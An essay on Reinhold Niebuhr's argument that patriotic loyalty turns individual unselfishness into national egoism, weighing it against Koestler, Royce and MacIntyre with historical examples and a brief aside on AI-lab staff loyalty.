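# How loyalty turns individual unselfishness into group egoism

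## Niebuhr's claim and the terms it uses

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that people's unselfish loyalty to their nation makes the nation more selfish. A soldier leaves his family, lives on poor pay and risks his life, with little gain for himself. His government can use that courage to seize a neighbour's coalfields, which it could not attempt without soldiers willing to give so much. Unselfish loyalty to a company can have a similar, milder effect. An engineer works weekends for years because she loves her company, and its managers use the lead she has given them to squeeze suppliers who have nowhere else to sell.

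Niebuhr saw a paradox in patriotism, which he wrote "transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism". He was writing about nations, and his claim does not automatically apply to employers, because a company pays its people and they can usually leave.

### The pastor and his book

Niebuhr (1892–1971) was the son of a German immigrant pastor in Missouri. He studied at Yale, grew bored with the theory of knowledge, and in 1915 took over a Detroit church of eighteen families. Patterson writes in *The Making of a Christian Realist* that during Niebuhr's thirteen years there, the church grew to nearly 800 members and the city's population tripled as the car industry expanded. When he arrived, Niebuhr was a liberal Protestant of the period, confident that people were good and that history was progressing. Many such Protestants belonged to the Social Gospel movement, which hoped to reform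 industry by persuading the men who ran it to live by the Sermon on the Mount.

His experience in Detroit made him give this up. Henry Ford presented his labour policies as humanitarian, while Niebuhr was visiting the people those policies had worn out. One diary entry describes a man in his mid-fifties who had lost his job and then his health, and who knew almost nobody in the city. Niebuhr let unions hold rallies in his church when they were turned away elsewhere. He later judged that the sermons he and other ministers preached in those years had not changed collective behaviour "by a hair's breadth", though they may have comforted some individuals.

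The First World War probably has more to do with Niebuhr's claim about loyalty than Ford does. Niebuhr had defended the war. He later regretted doing so, decided that it had been a power struggle based on economic interests, and became a pacifist for some years. He also thought that the liberal churches had used their moral language to support nationalism. Ford was one powerful man with a flattering view of himself. In the war, millions of people who were nothing like him made real sacrifices, and on Niebuhr's later view they made them for something much less noble than they believed.

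In 1928 Niebuhr moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York, where he taught until 1960. He ran for Congress as a Socialist in 1930, and he wrote *Moral Man and Immoral Society* in the middle of the Depression.

Niebuhr argued in the book that the moral behaviour of individuals differs sharply from that of social groups, whether nations, races or economic classes. He thought that reason and persuasion can sometimes bring about just relations between individuals, but not between large groups, whose relations rest mainly on power. A tolerable justice therefore requires each group to have enough power to resist the groups that would exploit it. More intelligence and goodwill might soften the conflict but would not end it. Niebuhr admitted in his introduction that the title draws the contrast too sharply, but he kept it as a fair guide to the argument.

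Niebuhr continued to qualify the title but kept the thesis. *The Recovery of Liberalism* (Little, 1993) traces his restatements. In a 1960 preface, Niebuhr wrote that he had changed his mind about many things but that experience since 1932 had confirmed the basic thesis. In 1965 he called the thesis "the obvious one" and repeated someone's suggestion that a better title would be *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*. Little also finds remarks by Niebuhr from the 1940s and 1950s that seem to weaken the distinction between individuals and groups, but doubts that he ever adjusted the rest of his thinking to match.

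This matters less for the claim about loyalty than one might expect, because the claim requires only that people sometimes give to their group unselfishly. The not-so-moral man can do that too, without being good in general.

### Three explanations of why groups behave badly

The book's general thesis is the part that became widely known. Martin Luther King, in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail", credited Niebuhr with the observation that "groups tend to be more immoral than individuals". Niebuhr gave several explanations for this, which are easy to confuse with one another.

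One of Niebuhr's claims is that groups reason worse than individuals do. A person can feel sympathy for someone in front of them and notice their own hypocrisy. A nation has no comparable faculty, only procedures and officials, and most of the people its decisions hurt are far away. Niebuhr thought that individuals find it hard to see their own faults and that nations find it even harder.

Selfishness also adds up across a group. Each citizen would like to be somewhat richer and safer at someone else's expense. Most would be ashamed to act on that wish alone, but together they can vote for it, and each feels less of the shame. Niebuhr writes that a weakness of individual moral life is "simply raised to the nth degree" in the life of a nation.

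Neither explanation would surprise many people, and both suggest a remedy. If a group's selfishness is the sum of its members' selfishness, making the members less selfish should make the group less selfish. If groups reason badly, better procedures should help.

Of Niebuhr's three explanations, the one based on loyalty is the surprising one because it starts from a virtue. Niebuhr granted that loyalty to a nation is a high form of altruism compared with narrower attachments, such as caring only about one's own household. But he argued that this devotion can become so complete that citizens stop judging what the nation does, which leaves it free to use its power without moral restraint. He concluded that "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations." This was more damaging to the Social Gospel than the other two explanations, because the movement's remedy was more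 unselfishness.

A thought experiment distinguishes the three explanations. Suppose a company that treats its customers badly replaces half of its staff with people who are much more willing to sacrifice themselves. If the problem was the sum of everyone's greed, the company should improve. If the problem was poor collective reasoning, not much should change unless the new people bring better procedures. If the loyalty claim is right, the result depends on what the new people make sacrifices for. If they make them for the company, customers should fare worse than before, because the managers now have more effort at their disposal and fewer people questioning them.

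Niebuhr recognised that motives in real groups are mixed. He described national feeling as a "combination of unselfishness and vicarious selfishness", where vicarious selfishness means that people enjoy through their nation a power and prestige they could never have alone. This mixture makes it harder to test the claim that loyalty turns individual unselfishness into group egoism. When a devoted member takes pride in the group's victories or shares in its profits, some of what looked like sacrifice was made in exchange for a personal benefit. The case is then closer to one in which group egoism is the sum of the members' selfishness. A clean test would need members who give a great deal and get little back, even in pride.

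In *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*, the essayist Bromwich reads the passage on patriotism as describing how people take the generous instincts they might have shown to another person and project them onto a collective. He calls this an inversion of the parable of the Good Samaritan, since people now do for their own kind what they would not do for a stranger. He also insists that Niebuhr was lamenting the selfishness of nations, not excusing it as necessary, which fits Niebuhr's other writing from those years.

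The transfer reading is ambiguous, though. Bromwich himself says that much of this generosity could never be summoned without the collective. If so, the soldier's courage would not have existed without the nation, and could not have gone to a needy stranger instead. Outsiders could still suffer from what the nation did with that courage, but they would not have lost help they would otherwise have received. These are different harms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

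### What the words mean

Unselfishness, or altruism, is willingness to give up something, such as money, time, safety or a career, for the good of others. The others may be four people in a trench or the whole human race. Much of Niebuhr's argument depends on this range, because a person can be entirely unselfish towards colleagues and indifferent to everybody else.

Group egoism, which Niebuhr also called "collective egoism", is a group's pursuit of its own power, wealth or standing with little regard for outsiders. Outsiders are people who do not belong to the group but are affected by its actions. A nation's outsiders are mostly foreigners, while a company's include its customers, its competitors, the people who live near its factories and sometimes the general public. A group can pursue its own interests without being egoistic, as a bakery does when it grows rich by selling good bread.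 The bakery would be egoistic if it grew rich by selling bread that its owners knew was contaminated.

Loyalty is a lasting attachment to a group, a person or a cause that makes someone put its good before their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Loyalty*, the philosopher John Kleinig defines it more technically as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may be to one's disadvantage. He argues that the test of loyalty is whether a person stays when staying is against their interests, not how warmly they feel. He adds that the attachment must be valued "though not necessarily valuable", so people can be loyal to a crime family as well as to a hospital. Loyal people also come to think of the group as theirs, and feel pride or shame at what it does.

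Loyalty does not seem to involve harm to outsiders by definition. The legal scholar George Fletcher held that every loyalty involves three parties, because being loyal to one party means refusing to desert it for a competitor. Kleinig replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of someone who gets out of bed at two in the morning to collect a friend whose car has broken down. The loyal friend loses sleep, but there is no rival. Even where there are third parties, people can favour their own children without running down other people's. If loyalty meant hostility to outsiders, Niebuhr's claim would be true by definition and not very interesting. His claim is instead about what loyalty causes, so it could be false, or true only of some groups.

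Some philosophers, R. E. Ewin among them, hold that loyalty requires people to set their own good judgment aside. Kleinig disagrees, and points to the familiar idea of a loyal opposition. The definition used above is also neutral on this question. Critical loyalty is an attachment that leaves the member able to judge and oppose what the group does, and how common it is in practice is an empirical question.

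### Loyal to what?

Members of a nation or a company can be loyal to several different things within it, and these loyalties look alike from outside as long as they lead to the same actions. People were already distinguishing between them as feudal monarchy declined, when subjects distressed by a corrupt king took care to say that they were still loyal to the institution of kingship, partly to avoid a charge of treason.

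A member of a modern organisation can be loyal to at least four things: the organisation, its leader, their colleagues and the organisation's stated purpose. Suppose a chemist at a drug company discovers that its best-selling medicine damages the heart, and that the founder has known for a year.

- If she is loyal to the organisation, she wants the company to come through this. She will press for a change inside it and hesitate over anything that could bankrupt it.
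- If she is loyal to the founder, she will look for an innocent explanation and try to shield him. Were he to leave and start another company, she would be tempted to go with him.
- If she is loyal to her colleagues, she thinks of the people in her corridor and their mortgages. She does not want to be the one who costs them their jobs, and if they all sign a statement she will probably sign it too.
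- If she is loyal to the stated purpose, which is to make sick people well, she has a reason to go to the regulator even if the company does not survive it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the last of these is loyalty at all. Some hold that people can be loyal only to persons and groups, and that devotion to a principle should be called commitment or integrity. Josiah Royce, who built an ethical theory on loyalty in 1908, defined it as devotion to a cause. Kleinig leans towards the narrower usage. The wider one is more convenient for organisations that publish a purpose and recruit people by it. It also makes it easy to describe the chemist as having two loyalties that now conflict.

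The four objects of loyalty also bear differently on Niebuhr's claim. The company, the founder and the colleagues are all on the inside, and only the purpose can be to benefit outsiders. Loyalty to the purpose is therefore the most likely source of resistance when the company starts to harm outsiders, but it is not dependable. Kleinig observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who identify with a group usually presume that its values match their own. A member who presumes this may be slow to notice when they no longer match. A chemist who believes that only her company can cure a certain disease will protect it for the patients' sake, and will then behave very much like someone who cares only about the company.

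So an act of loyalty seldom shows what the person is loyal to. When almost all the staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, threatened to resign in November 2023, they might have been acting out of loyalty to any of the four, or to none of them.

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, make a good test case for Niebuhr's claim because many of their staff say they joined to serve humanity, which is a very unselfish reason to take a job. Their devotion could make the labs more dangerous to everyone else if Niebuhr was right, but it is one of outsiders' better protections if his critics are right.

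## Niebuhr's argument that devotion frees a group from moral restraint

Niebuhr made his case about loyalty in "The Morality of Nations", the fourth chapter of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*. The core of it fits into little more than one dense paragraph, which contains five separate claims:

1. Loyalty to a nation is real altruism compared with narrower loyalties.
2. It therefore attracts people's generous impulses. Someone who wants to give themselves to something larger will usually find that the largest thing on offer is their country.
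3. This devotion sometimes becomes so fervent that it almost destroys people's critical attitude.
4. Devotion without criticism gives a government power and frees it from moral restraint.
5. Little of the generosity goes any further, because the community of mankind is "too vague to inspire devotion".

Whether patriotism counts as altruism depends partly on how altruism is defined. A fisherman in Maine whose taxes pay for irrigation in Arizona gives something up for people he will never meet. To a Mexican farmer downstream who needs the same water, the fisherman is helping the other side. Niebuhr accepted both descriptions. Earlier in the book, he granted that patriotism is, from an absolute point of view, just another form of selfishness.

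According to Modern Age, the Detroit strikes convinced Niebuhr that all human action contains an ineradicable element of egoism. He probably believed that egoism is part of everything people do, but not all of it. His argument about loyalty requires this milder view, because if people were entirely selfish, they would have no unselfishness for patriotism to turn into group egoism.

### How a country attracts devotion

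Niebuhr thought that people become conscious of a group as large as a nation only through symbols, and governments have the best ones: flags, parades, warships and in some countries a royal family. Governments also benefit from feelings that have little to do with politics. People love the hills and streets they grew up among, and Niebuhr observed that they tend to credit their country with these. Other communities compete badly with nations for loyalty. A company, for example, has much weaker symbols, such as a logo and an annual party. The churches competed successfully while they could still claim to be universal, and Niebuhr thought that social class might do so one day.

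In ordinary times all this produces only a mild attachment to one's country. The attachment becomes fervent in a crisis, when conflict with another country makes one's own suddenly vivid. Citizens are therefore most devoted and least critical when their government is most likely to be hurting foreigners. Niebuhr added that governments can always present an attack as a defence, so they can draw on this fervour even in a crisis they created.

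Criticism also starts to look like disloyalty. A country at war gains from unity, and a critic who wants it to behave better disturbs that unity about as much as one who wants it to lose. Niebuhr thought it was probably inevitable that societies would confuse the two, although he allowed that criticism could be loyal. Americans of his generation had seen this happen. In *Conscience and Compulsion* (1917), the philosopher John Dewey described idealistic young people whose impulse towards loyalty and service conflicted with their belief that war was murder. Newspapers accused them of being pro-German or traitors. Dewey supported the war but thought these young people deserved better treatment.

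Niebuhr was harsher about educated people than about simple patriots. A simple patriot, he thought, takes his own country for the whole of society and sees no conflict between serving it and serving the good. Educated people know that moral values must hold for everyone, so they cannot give themselves to a purely national aim. They need to believe that their country is fighting for civilisation, and they are better than most at finding reasons to believe it. The American record in 1917 fits this account. In *The War and the Intellectuals*, Bourne (1917) complained bitterly that socialists, professors and writers had competed to give the war their intellectual support. The Nation's *We Enter WWI* credited the country with carrying the principles of honourable individual conduct into its foreign policy more successfully than any other great nation, which is close to what Niebuhr later held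 that no nation could do. As Bromwich notes in the London Review of Books, Niebuhr wrote in *The Irony of American History* (1952) that a nation refuses to go to war unless someone can prove that its interests are in danger, and continues the war only if someone can prove that much more than its interests is at stake.

### The Agadir crisis

Niebuhr illustrated the chapter with a speech that David Lloyd George, then Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave at the Mansion House in London in July 1911. France had sent troops into Morocco that spring. Germany wanted something in return for accepting French control there, and sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir. Lloyd George said he would make great sacrifices to preserve peace. But if peace required Britain to let other powers treat it as if it did not matter where its vital interests were affected, he said, then peace would be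 "a humiliation intolerable for a great country like ours to endure".

Niebuhr saw the affair as a quarrel between marauding nations over how to divide Africa. He was struck that a minister could offer to sacrifice his countrymen's lives over a question of prestige and expect them to agree. He thought no national ambition seemed too base or petty to win the support of most patriots.

The speech illustrates well how devotion turns into power. Lloyd George was not a jingoist, and had become famous partly by opposing the Boer War. His threat was credible only because German ministers had reason to think that ordinary Britons would honour it, so the government gained from the public's devotion before anyone had to die. In November Germany settled for a piece of the French Congo, and France kept its hold on Morocco.

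The speech is weaker evidence for Niebuhr's claim. It shows what a politician hoped to get from the public, which may be more than the public would have given. Less than a month later, British railway workers began their first national strike, which suggests that devotion to the nation had not overridden their other concerns.

A stronger case came three years later, when about two and a half million British men volunteered for the army before conscription began. They gave a great deal, and many got nothing back. But some enlisted to defend Belgium, which Germany had just invaded, so their sacrifice was partly for outsiders. Niebuhr could reply that governments attach a universal cause to a national one in this way. That reply has some force, but it would be more convincing if he had said how to recognise when the universal cause was real.

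### Vicarious selfishness

So far Niebuhr has explained how devotion gives a government power and removes its critics, but not why the government would then act selfishly. A government with devoted, uncritical citizens could use their devotion for famine relief abroad, so the wish to dominate must come from something else.

Niebuhr gave two explanations for national selfishness. He thought that ruling classes often pursued their own profit in the nation's name, and that ordinary people were vicariously selfish. An ordinary man's egoism is held in check by his limited abilities and by neighbours who will not put up with bullying, so he finds an outlet for it by projecting his ego onto his country. A clerk who would never push ahead in a queue may be delighted when his government takes an island by threatening to shell it.

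Unselfishness leads people to serve as soldiers, pay taxes and endure hardship patiently. Vicarious selfishness leads the public to support using these sacrifices against others. The same person may have both motives, or only one. A boy may enlist without caring much about national prestige, while his uncle, who will never fight, cares only about that.

If that division is common, Niebuhr's paradox is partly that some people's generosity serves other people's vanity. The boy has handed over his effort without asking how the government will use it, but he has not become selfish, even vicariously. His failure to ask is an example of the loss of criticism discussed earlier.

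### Why the loss of criticism matters most

The staff of a building firm might work late for years out of devotion and still all refuse to use cement they know to be bad. Their devotion would make the firm more powerful, but its managers would not be free to use that power as they liked. Tenants would probably be safer in this firm's buildings than in those of a firm with less devoted staff. Niebuhr's conclusion follows only if the devotion that keeps the staff working late also tends to weaken their refusal to use bad cement.

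Whether devotion frees a group from moral restraint is an empirical question, and Niebuhr offered examples rather than systematic evidence. Whether national loyalty absorbs people's generous impulses, and how much of their generosity then reaches foreigners, are also empirical questions. The claim that power without criticism is power without restraint seems more like a logical argument, but it leaves out other restraints. Courts, rival powers and lack of money sometimes stop governments, and occasionally leaders' own consciences do too.

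Niebuhr also conflated two ways a devoted citizen might fail, by not judging the country and by not acting on that judgment. He wrote as if devotion mainly stops people from judging, but many people judge their country soundly and still serve it.

Some people go along with their group out of fear. In 1917 and 1918, according to *Culture vs Kultur or a Clash of Civilizations*, Americans could regard any outspoken opponent of the war as a traitor, whether a professor or a factory worker. Nobody knows how many scholars disagreed with the war but kept silent. Their silence was as useful to the government as devotion would have been, but it may have had nothing to do with unselfishness.

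Others go on serving because they feel responsible for their fellow members. Niebuhr came near this point in February 1941, while arguing with Christian pacifists. His essay *Christian Faith and the World Crisis* (Religion Online) distinguishes an individual's self-sacrifice from a political policy that sacrifices other people's interests. It may be very noble for a person to give up their own life or property, but a politician who gives up the interests of millions of citizens is giving away what belongs to those citizens.

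A person's unselfishness towards her own group can make her act selfishly on its behalf. A hospital director who would readily cut her own salary may still fight another hospital for a grant that it needs more, because the money would go to her patients and nurses. Her judgment is intact, and she may even know that the other hospital has the better claim.

Niebuhr's argument is therefore more plausible if it is about how people act. Devotion then has to keep people from opposing what their group does, whether or not they are also kept from seeing it. This version makes testable predictions.

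The clearest refutation of Niebuhr's argument would be evidence that a group's most devoted members object at least as often as its less devoted ones when the group harms outsiders. They would have to object at some personal risk, since private complaints do not restrain the group. It would also count heavily against Niebuhr if groups with very devoted members treated outsiders no worse than equally powerful groups with less devoted members. And if people started objecting as soon as it became safe, fear would explain their earlier silence better than devotion does. Experimenters have since tested parts of his argument.

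Niebuhr's argument is hard to test against wartime history because, within a few weeks, a war makes people more devoted, puts them in danger, and gives the authorities new ways to punish dissent.

Individual dissenters do not settle whether Niebuhr was right either. He wrote only that devotion becomes this intense "on occasion", and he expected people with wider loyalties to remain a minority. These qualifications are reasonable, but they let his argument accommodate almost any single counterexample. Dewey's young objectors could count in his favour, because they faced abuse for disloyalty, or equally against him, because they were among the most idealistic people in the country and their idealism made them hesitate.

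### Why wider sympathy would not be enough

Niebuhr rejected the hope of many liberal reformers of his day that people, having learned to care about a tribe, then a city, then a nation, would learn through education to care about everyone. Each earlier widening of concern had brought some peace to people who used to fight one another, but it had also produced larger groups that could fight on a larger scale. On this view, people who come to care about their whole nation give their government more support to draw on, without getting most of the way towards caring about mankind.

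A hypothetical example shows what the reformers left out. Suppose a campaign for kindness persuades people in some country to give ten more hours a month to others, nine to their country and one to foreigners. Whether the foreigners are better off overall depends on how the government uses the nine hours. The campaign has done some good if the government puts them into schools. But if it puts two of them into an army that takes the foreigners' land, the hour of help will not make up for the loss.

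Niebuhr's word "vain" is too strong as a general verdict on extending people's sympathies. The result depends on how much of their generosity reaches people in other countries and on what the government does with the rest. But Niebuhr was right that the reformers could not take the nine hours for granted.

In the same year the French philosopher Henri Bergson rejected the same hope in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion*. He called a society closed if its members hold together, care little about the rest of humanity and stay ready to fight. An open society would in principle include everyone. Bergson thought that expanding a closed society could never make it open, because families and nations both have outsiders and mankind has none. He believed that love of humanity comes instead from rare mystics and moral heroes, whose example others follow.

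Niebuhr thinks mankind is too vague an idea to inspire devotion. This obstacle is less absolute than Bergson's, since someone might find a way to make the idea vivid. Niebuhr also argues that devotion destroys the judgment of a group's members. Bergson doesn't need this step because he treats readiness for war as part of the closed society from the start. His account is therefore less surprising than Niebuhr's, and less useful for explaining why one devoted group behaves worse than another.

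Niebuhr thought goodwill would not restrain groups, so he looked mostly to the balance of power. Patterson's *Love and Justice* describes how he applied this idea in the United States. He supported trade unions because workers needed to protect themselves from employers, and Roosevelt's New Deal because it used political power to check economic power. He then wanted people to watch the government too. But a union strong enough to stand up to Ford needs devoted members. Niebuhr defended workers' morale, even though his argument about loyalty also applies to unions.

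Niebuhr also saw a possible remedy in Gandhi's campaigns. According to Bromwich, he valued non-violence partly because it can shake people's belief that their own interests are the same as peace and order. That belief is hard to keep while watching a policeman club a man and a woman who are standing quietly in a boycott line. Of the remedies Niebuhr considered, non-violence comes closest to reversing the loss of criticism itself.

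Niebuhr pointed out that Gandhi's boycott of British cotton left children in Manchester undernourished. Even a movement that relied on self-sacrifice harmed outsiders who had not volunteered to suffer for it. Niebuhr also doubted that people wholly inside a nation would ever criticise it "as severely as the nation ought to be criticised". He thought this required a group standing partly outside the nation.

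### Niebuhr's earlier and later versions

Niebuhr first published on the subject at the age of 24. In "The Nation's Crime Against the Individual", which appeared in the *Atlantic* in 1916, he argued that the crime lay in using men's sacrifices for ends that were not worth a life, not in forcing the sacrifices, which men made willingly. He saw the soldier as the victim in this article, but by 1932 he was at least as concerned with the people against whom a country uses its soldiers.

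Niebuhr supported the war even after writing the essay. *The Disputed Legacy of Reinhold Niebuhr*, in First Things, quotes a diary entry in which he said he was "done with the war business", but he did not write it until 1923. German-Americans like him had good reason to display their loyalty during the war, so it is hard to separate his fear from his devotion. Still, he gave his country his devotion after thinking hard about how nations waste it.

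In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, whose first volume came out in 1941, Niebuhr restated the argument in terms of pride. He argued that groups are more arrogant, hypocritical and ruthless than individuals, and that states are the worst because they have the most power and the most impressive symbols.

In 1932 Niebuhr had described loyalty to a group as a mixture of altruism and vicarious selfishness, but by 1941 he gave altruism a much smaller part. Although he still allowed that people can lose themselves in something larger by joining a nation in its pride, he stressed that they also gain a sense of their own importance that would look absurd if they claimed it individually. This makes the theory less paradoxical and closer to the ordinary view that a group's faults are the sum of its members' faults.

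Niebuhr also came to think that people could worship a political system as blindly as a country. In August 1947, a few months after President Truman pledged to fight communism around the world, *Time* magazine reported Niebuhr's warning that the new American idolatry might be "a blind, uncritical worship of democracy" (Gaston, 2014, *A Bad Kind of Magic*). Niebuhr believed in democracy himself, so he evidently thought devotion could be dangerous even when the cause was good.

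Niebuhr made his best-known corrections in *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965). He regretted having called people's persistent self-regard "original sin" because the phrase, which he still thought accurate, had put off the secular readers he most wanted to persuade. He also wrote more warmly about how people become capable of generosity, which he now thought depended less on willpower than on the security of being loved by others.

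None of this amounts to withdrawing the claim about patriotism, but another idea in the book changes Niebuhr's account. He now saw the tribal limits of people's sense of obligation as a chief source of their inhumanity. Even people with strong consciences and excellent critical faculties can do terrible things to outsiders if they do not feel that they owe them anything.

The staff of a mining company might be devoted to it and complain constantly about its safety record underground, but never mention the river it is poisoning. They look like a counterexample on the 1932 account, since devotion has not silenced them, but they are a typical case on the 1965 account. A test of the argument therefore has to ask both whether devoted members criticise their group and on whose behalf they do it.

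### Koestler on the altruism of group members

Arthur Koestler, a writer and former Communist, reached nearly the same conclusion as Niebuhr. In *The Predicament of Man*, an excerpt from his book *The Ghost in the Machine*, he wrote that "the egotism of the group feeds on the altruism of its members." He argued that moralists had spent three or four thousand years attacking the wrong fault, selfishness, when selfish criminals have killed few people compared with those who killed for a god, a king or a future classless society.

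Koestler explained this with an example. Mrs Brown's husband has died, and her friend Mrs Smith weeps with her. As she weeps, Mrs Smith forgets her own worries and jealousies, so sympathy has made her less selfish. But sharing someone's feelings means feeling them too, and the next feeling may be anger. A reader who pities Oliver Twist wants to strangle Fagin. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony makes the Roman crowd cry over Caesar's wounds before it starts shouting for revenge. People can indulge this anger with a clean conscience because they feel it on someone else's behalf.

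In Niebuhr's account, the patriot is indirectly selfish because he enjoys power through his country. Koestler adds that a patriot can feel outrage on his country's behalf without wanting any power or prestige. If Koestler is right, devoted people may support harming outsiders even when they have no hidden selfish motive.

Koestler's historical evidence is much weaker than his psychology. He compared the victims of robbers and murderers with the victims of religious and political wars, and attributed the first group's deaths to selfishness and the second's to devotion. But a war can have both devoted soldiers and greedy ministers, which is roughly what Niebuhr concluded about the First World War, and Koestler had no way of telling how many deaths each motive caused.

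Koestler's own description of army life is also a problem for his argument. The private soldiers he describes wait, grumble, think about sex and hope to go home. They do not hate the enemy, which supports his view that wars do not come from personal aggression, but they do not sound possessed by devotion either. A great many of the soldiers in the wars he had in mind were conscripts.

He also suggested that the human brain had evolved too fast and might have a kind of paranoia built in. The political theorist Crick (1982) set out the obvious objections, including that such hypotheses are interesting but "virtually untenable". The argument about loyalty does not depend on these hypotheses.

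Koestler did not think every attachment to a group has these effects. He called loyalty noble and said that group violence requires it, not that loyalty must lead to violence. He distinguished identification, in which people surrender part of their individuality to the group along with their critical faculties and sense of responsibility, from integration, in which they belong to the group but remain answerable for what they do. He thought mature forms of belonging had always been the exception. But he gave no way to tell, before a group does something wrong, whether a devoted member has surrendered their judgment.

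## The case that loyalty can widen concern and support criticism

Koestler could not predict which devoted people would go along with a wrong, but the American philosopher Josiah Royce thought he could at least identify which causes deserve devotion. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), he argued that loyalty is the root of every other virtue, and that people can serve their own cause without damaging anyone else's. If he was right, Niebuhr was describing loyalty gone wrong, and the remedy is to improve loyalty rather than reduce it.

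### Royce's rule

Royce gave the lectures that became the book in Boston at the end of 1907. He took his title from a work by Rudolf Steinmetz, a Dutch ethnologist who thought that abolishing war would deprive civilisation of one of its greatest goods, because war gives people such an opportunity for devotion. Royce wanted to separate loyalty from war, and his examples of loyal people include letter carriers and housemaids as well as soldiers.

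The cause to which a loyal person is willingly devoted was, for Royce, something that joins several people in a common life, such as a friendship, a family or a country. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Devotion to a cause is the best thing in a person's life, because people want both to assert themselves and to belong, and only a cause they have made their own lets them do both. This holds even for a pirate and his ship.
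2. Other people, including enemies, need it just as much.
3. A cause that lives by destroying other people's loyalties therefore destroys the very thing that makes it valuable to its own members. Royce called such causes predatory, and evil.
4. So people should choose and serve their causes in a way that leaves more loyalty in the world.

Royce called this rule "loyalty to loyalty". It is an alternative to Niebuhr's view that mankind is too vague to inspire devotion. Royce accepted that nobody can be loyal to a barren abstraction, but he thought people serve mankind's loyalties through their own particular cause, by telling the truth, keeping promises and dealing honestly, since everyone else's causes depend on that general trust. He also thought that people who see loyalty in a stranger become more capable of it themselves.

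Royce's best example is a friend from his youth, a scholar whose chief wanted him to help deceive the public about a matter of fact. The friend could have kept a career he loved by going along, but he told the truth and spent the rest of his life in obscurity. Royce believed that standards of scientific honesty in America were higher because of him.

Niebuhr could say instead that the man broke with his chief because he was honest. Whether honesty is a kind of loyalty matters, because if every right act counts as loyalty, the claim that loyalty supports criticism is true by definition and no longer describes how devoted subordinates usually behave when their chief lies. First Things' *The limits of loyalty* reports a related complaint from the social philosopher Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, who thought Royce was trying to explain everything by one virtue and that loyalty "can never justify a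 decisive break". A man who leaves his parents for the woman he marries, for example, is not doing it out of loyalty.

A more serious problem is that someone deeply devoted to a cause may be unable to apply the rule. Royce's favourite example of loyalty comes from January 1642, when Charles I brought soldiers to the House of Commons to arrest several members and asked the Speaker, William Lenthall, whether he could see them. Lenthall knelt and replied that he had "neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak" except as the House commanded. In this case devotion restrained power, because he was shielding his colleagues from someone much stronger. But a press officer could give the same answer when a reporter asks whether his company's tablets are making people ill. Lenthall was still Speaker in December 1648, when the army expelled the members it disliked from the House. Someone who sees only as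 the House commands would find it hard to recognise that such an expulsion had changed the institution he served.

Royce knew that loyalty can blind people. He pointed out that people singing war songs call enemy soldiers slaves for the same obedience they admire in their own soldiers. He answered that people should choose their causes instead of accepting the ones they were born into. But most of the choosing happens at the start, and afterwards he wanted the cause to possess them.

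Royce also allowed people to fight in defence of their cause, so a loyal person has to judge whether their own side is attacking or defending. In the First World War, Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim France as the champion of civilisation. Both were founders of sociology and probably as well equipped as anyone to see through such claims. After a German submarine sank the *Lusitania* in 1915, Royce urged Americans to give up their neutrality. He may well have been right, given what Germany had done to Belgium. But the rule cannot restrain anybody if each side applies it and finds the other side predatory.

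Foust's *Loyalty to Loyalty* (2012), a modern defence of Royce, considers the harder case of 11 September 2001, when people praised the loyalty of the firefighters who died and condemned that of the hijackers. An onlooker can easily use Royce's rule to tell the two loyalties apart, but it is hard to imagine the rule stopping a hijacker.

The rule may also miss some kinds of harm. Royce thought war does its worst harm by robbing the defeated of their causes, not by killing or impoverishing them. A tannery that slowly poisons a river may leave the loyalties of people downstream intact, and might even strengthen a few. Royce could answer that sick people serve their causes less well, but an employee checking whether the tannery attacks anyone's loyalties could easily conclude that it does not.

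Royce's optimism probably came partly from his metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004) describes him as the leading American proponent of absolute idealism, the view that everything, including what appears divided, is ultimately unified in one all-encompassing mind. Someone who believes that has reason to expect that different loyalties will ultimately prove compatible. Niebuhr, by contrast, expected the interests of large groups to keep conflicting.

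The rule is most useful to people who have not yet joined a group. A graduate choosing between two employers can ask which of them benefits at other people's expense, and has little reason to avoid an honest answer. She may find it harder to answer honestly after working for one of them for ten years.

### Loyalty with conditions

The American naval officer Stephen Decatur is said to have toasted "our country, right or wrong". *What Is Patriotism?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) suggests that the view behind the toast, that patriots owe their country unquestioning loyalty, may be the dominant one. Many philosophers think patriots can make their loyalty conditional. They have mostly been responding to Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that patriotism with too many conditions is hardly patriotism at all.

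MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, sets out the case for patriotism as a part of moral life. People learn morality from a particular community, in that community's version. The rules are justified by the good life they make possible, which is always some actual way of life. People also manage to keep the rules largely because those around them expect it. Someone cut off from their community is therefore likely to lose their moral standards, which makes loyalty to the community a precondition of morality rather than a rival to it.

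A patriot seems "emasculated" to people who hold this view if she promotes her country's interests only within limits that an impartial judge would accept. MacIntyre explained why with cases in which two communities need the same pasture or oil to survive. An impartial judge would count every person equally, while a patriot must side with her own people and may have to go to war for them. If she never does so when it matters, she is a patriot only in words.

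Even this demanding patriotism leaves room for criticism. MacIntyre allows patriots to oppose the government, its policies and the whole system of power, but not to question the nation "conceived as a project", which links a shared past to a future they are responsible for bringing about. His example is Adam von Trott, who worked inside Nazi Germany with the conservative opposition. The Nazis executed him after the 1944 attempt to kill Hitler.

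Von Trott's loyalty to Germany did not stop him from judging his government correctly, and he died opposing it. But his loyalty did affect whose interests he put first. He wanted to replace Hitler from within because he hoped to save the German state founded in 1871, which an Allied victory would destroy. To keep his position he had to appear to serve the regime, and MacIntyre accepts that he strengthened it by doing so. People in occupied Europe probably stood to gain more from a quick German defeat than from a better German government.

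MacIntyre conceded that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger" and that its defenders cannot rebut this charge. He thought impartial morality was dangerous too, because it leaves people's ties to one another open to endless questioning. In *Just patriotism?*, Macedo (2011) defends patriotism only conditionally and calls it a dangerous virtue even at its best.

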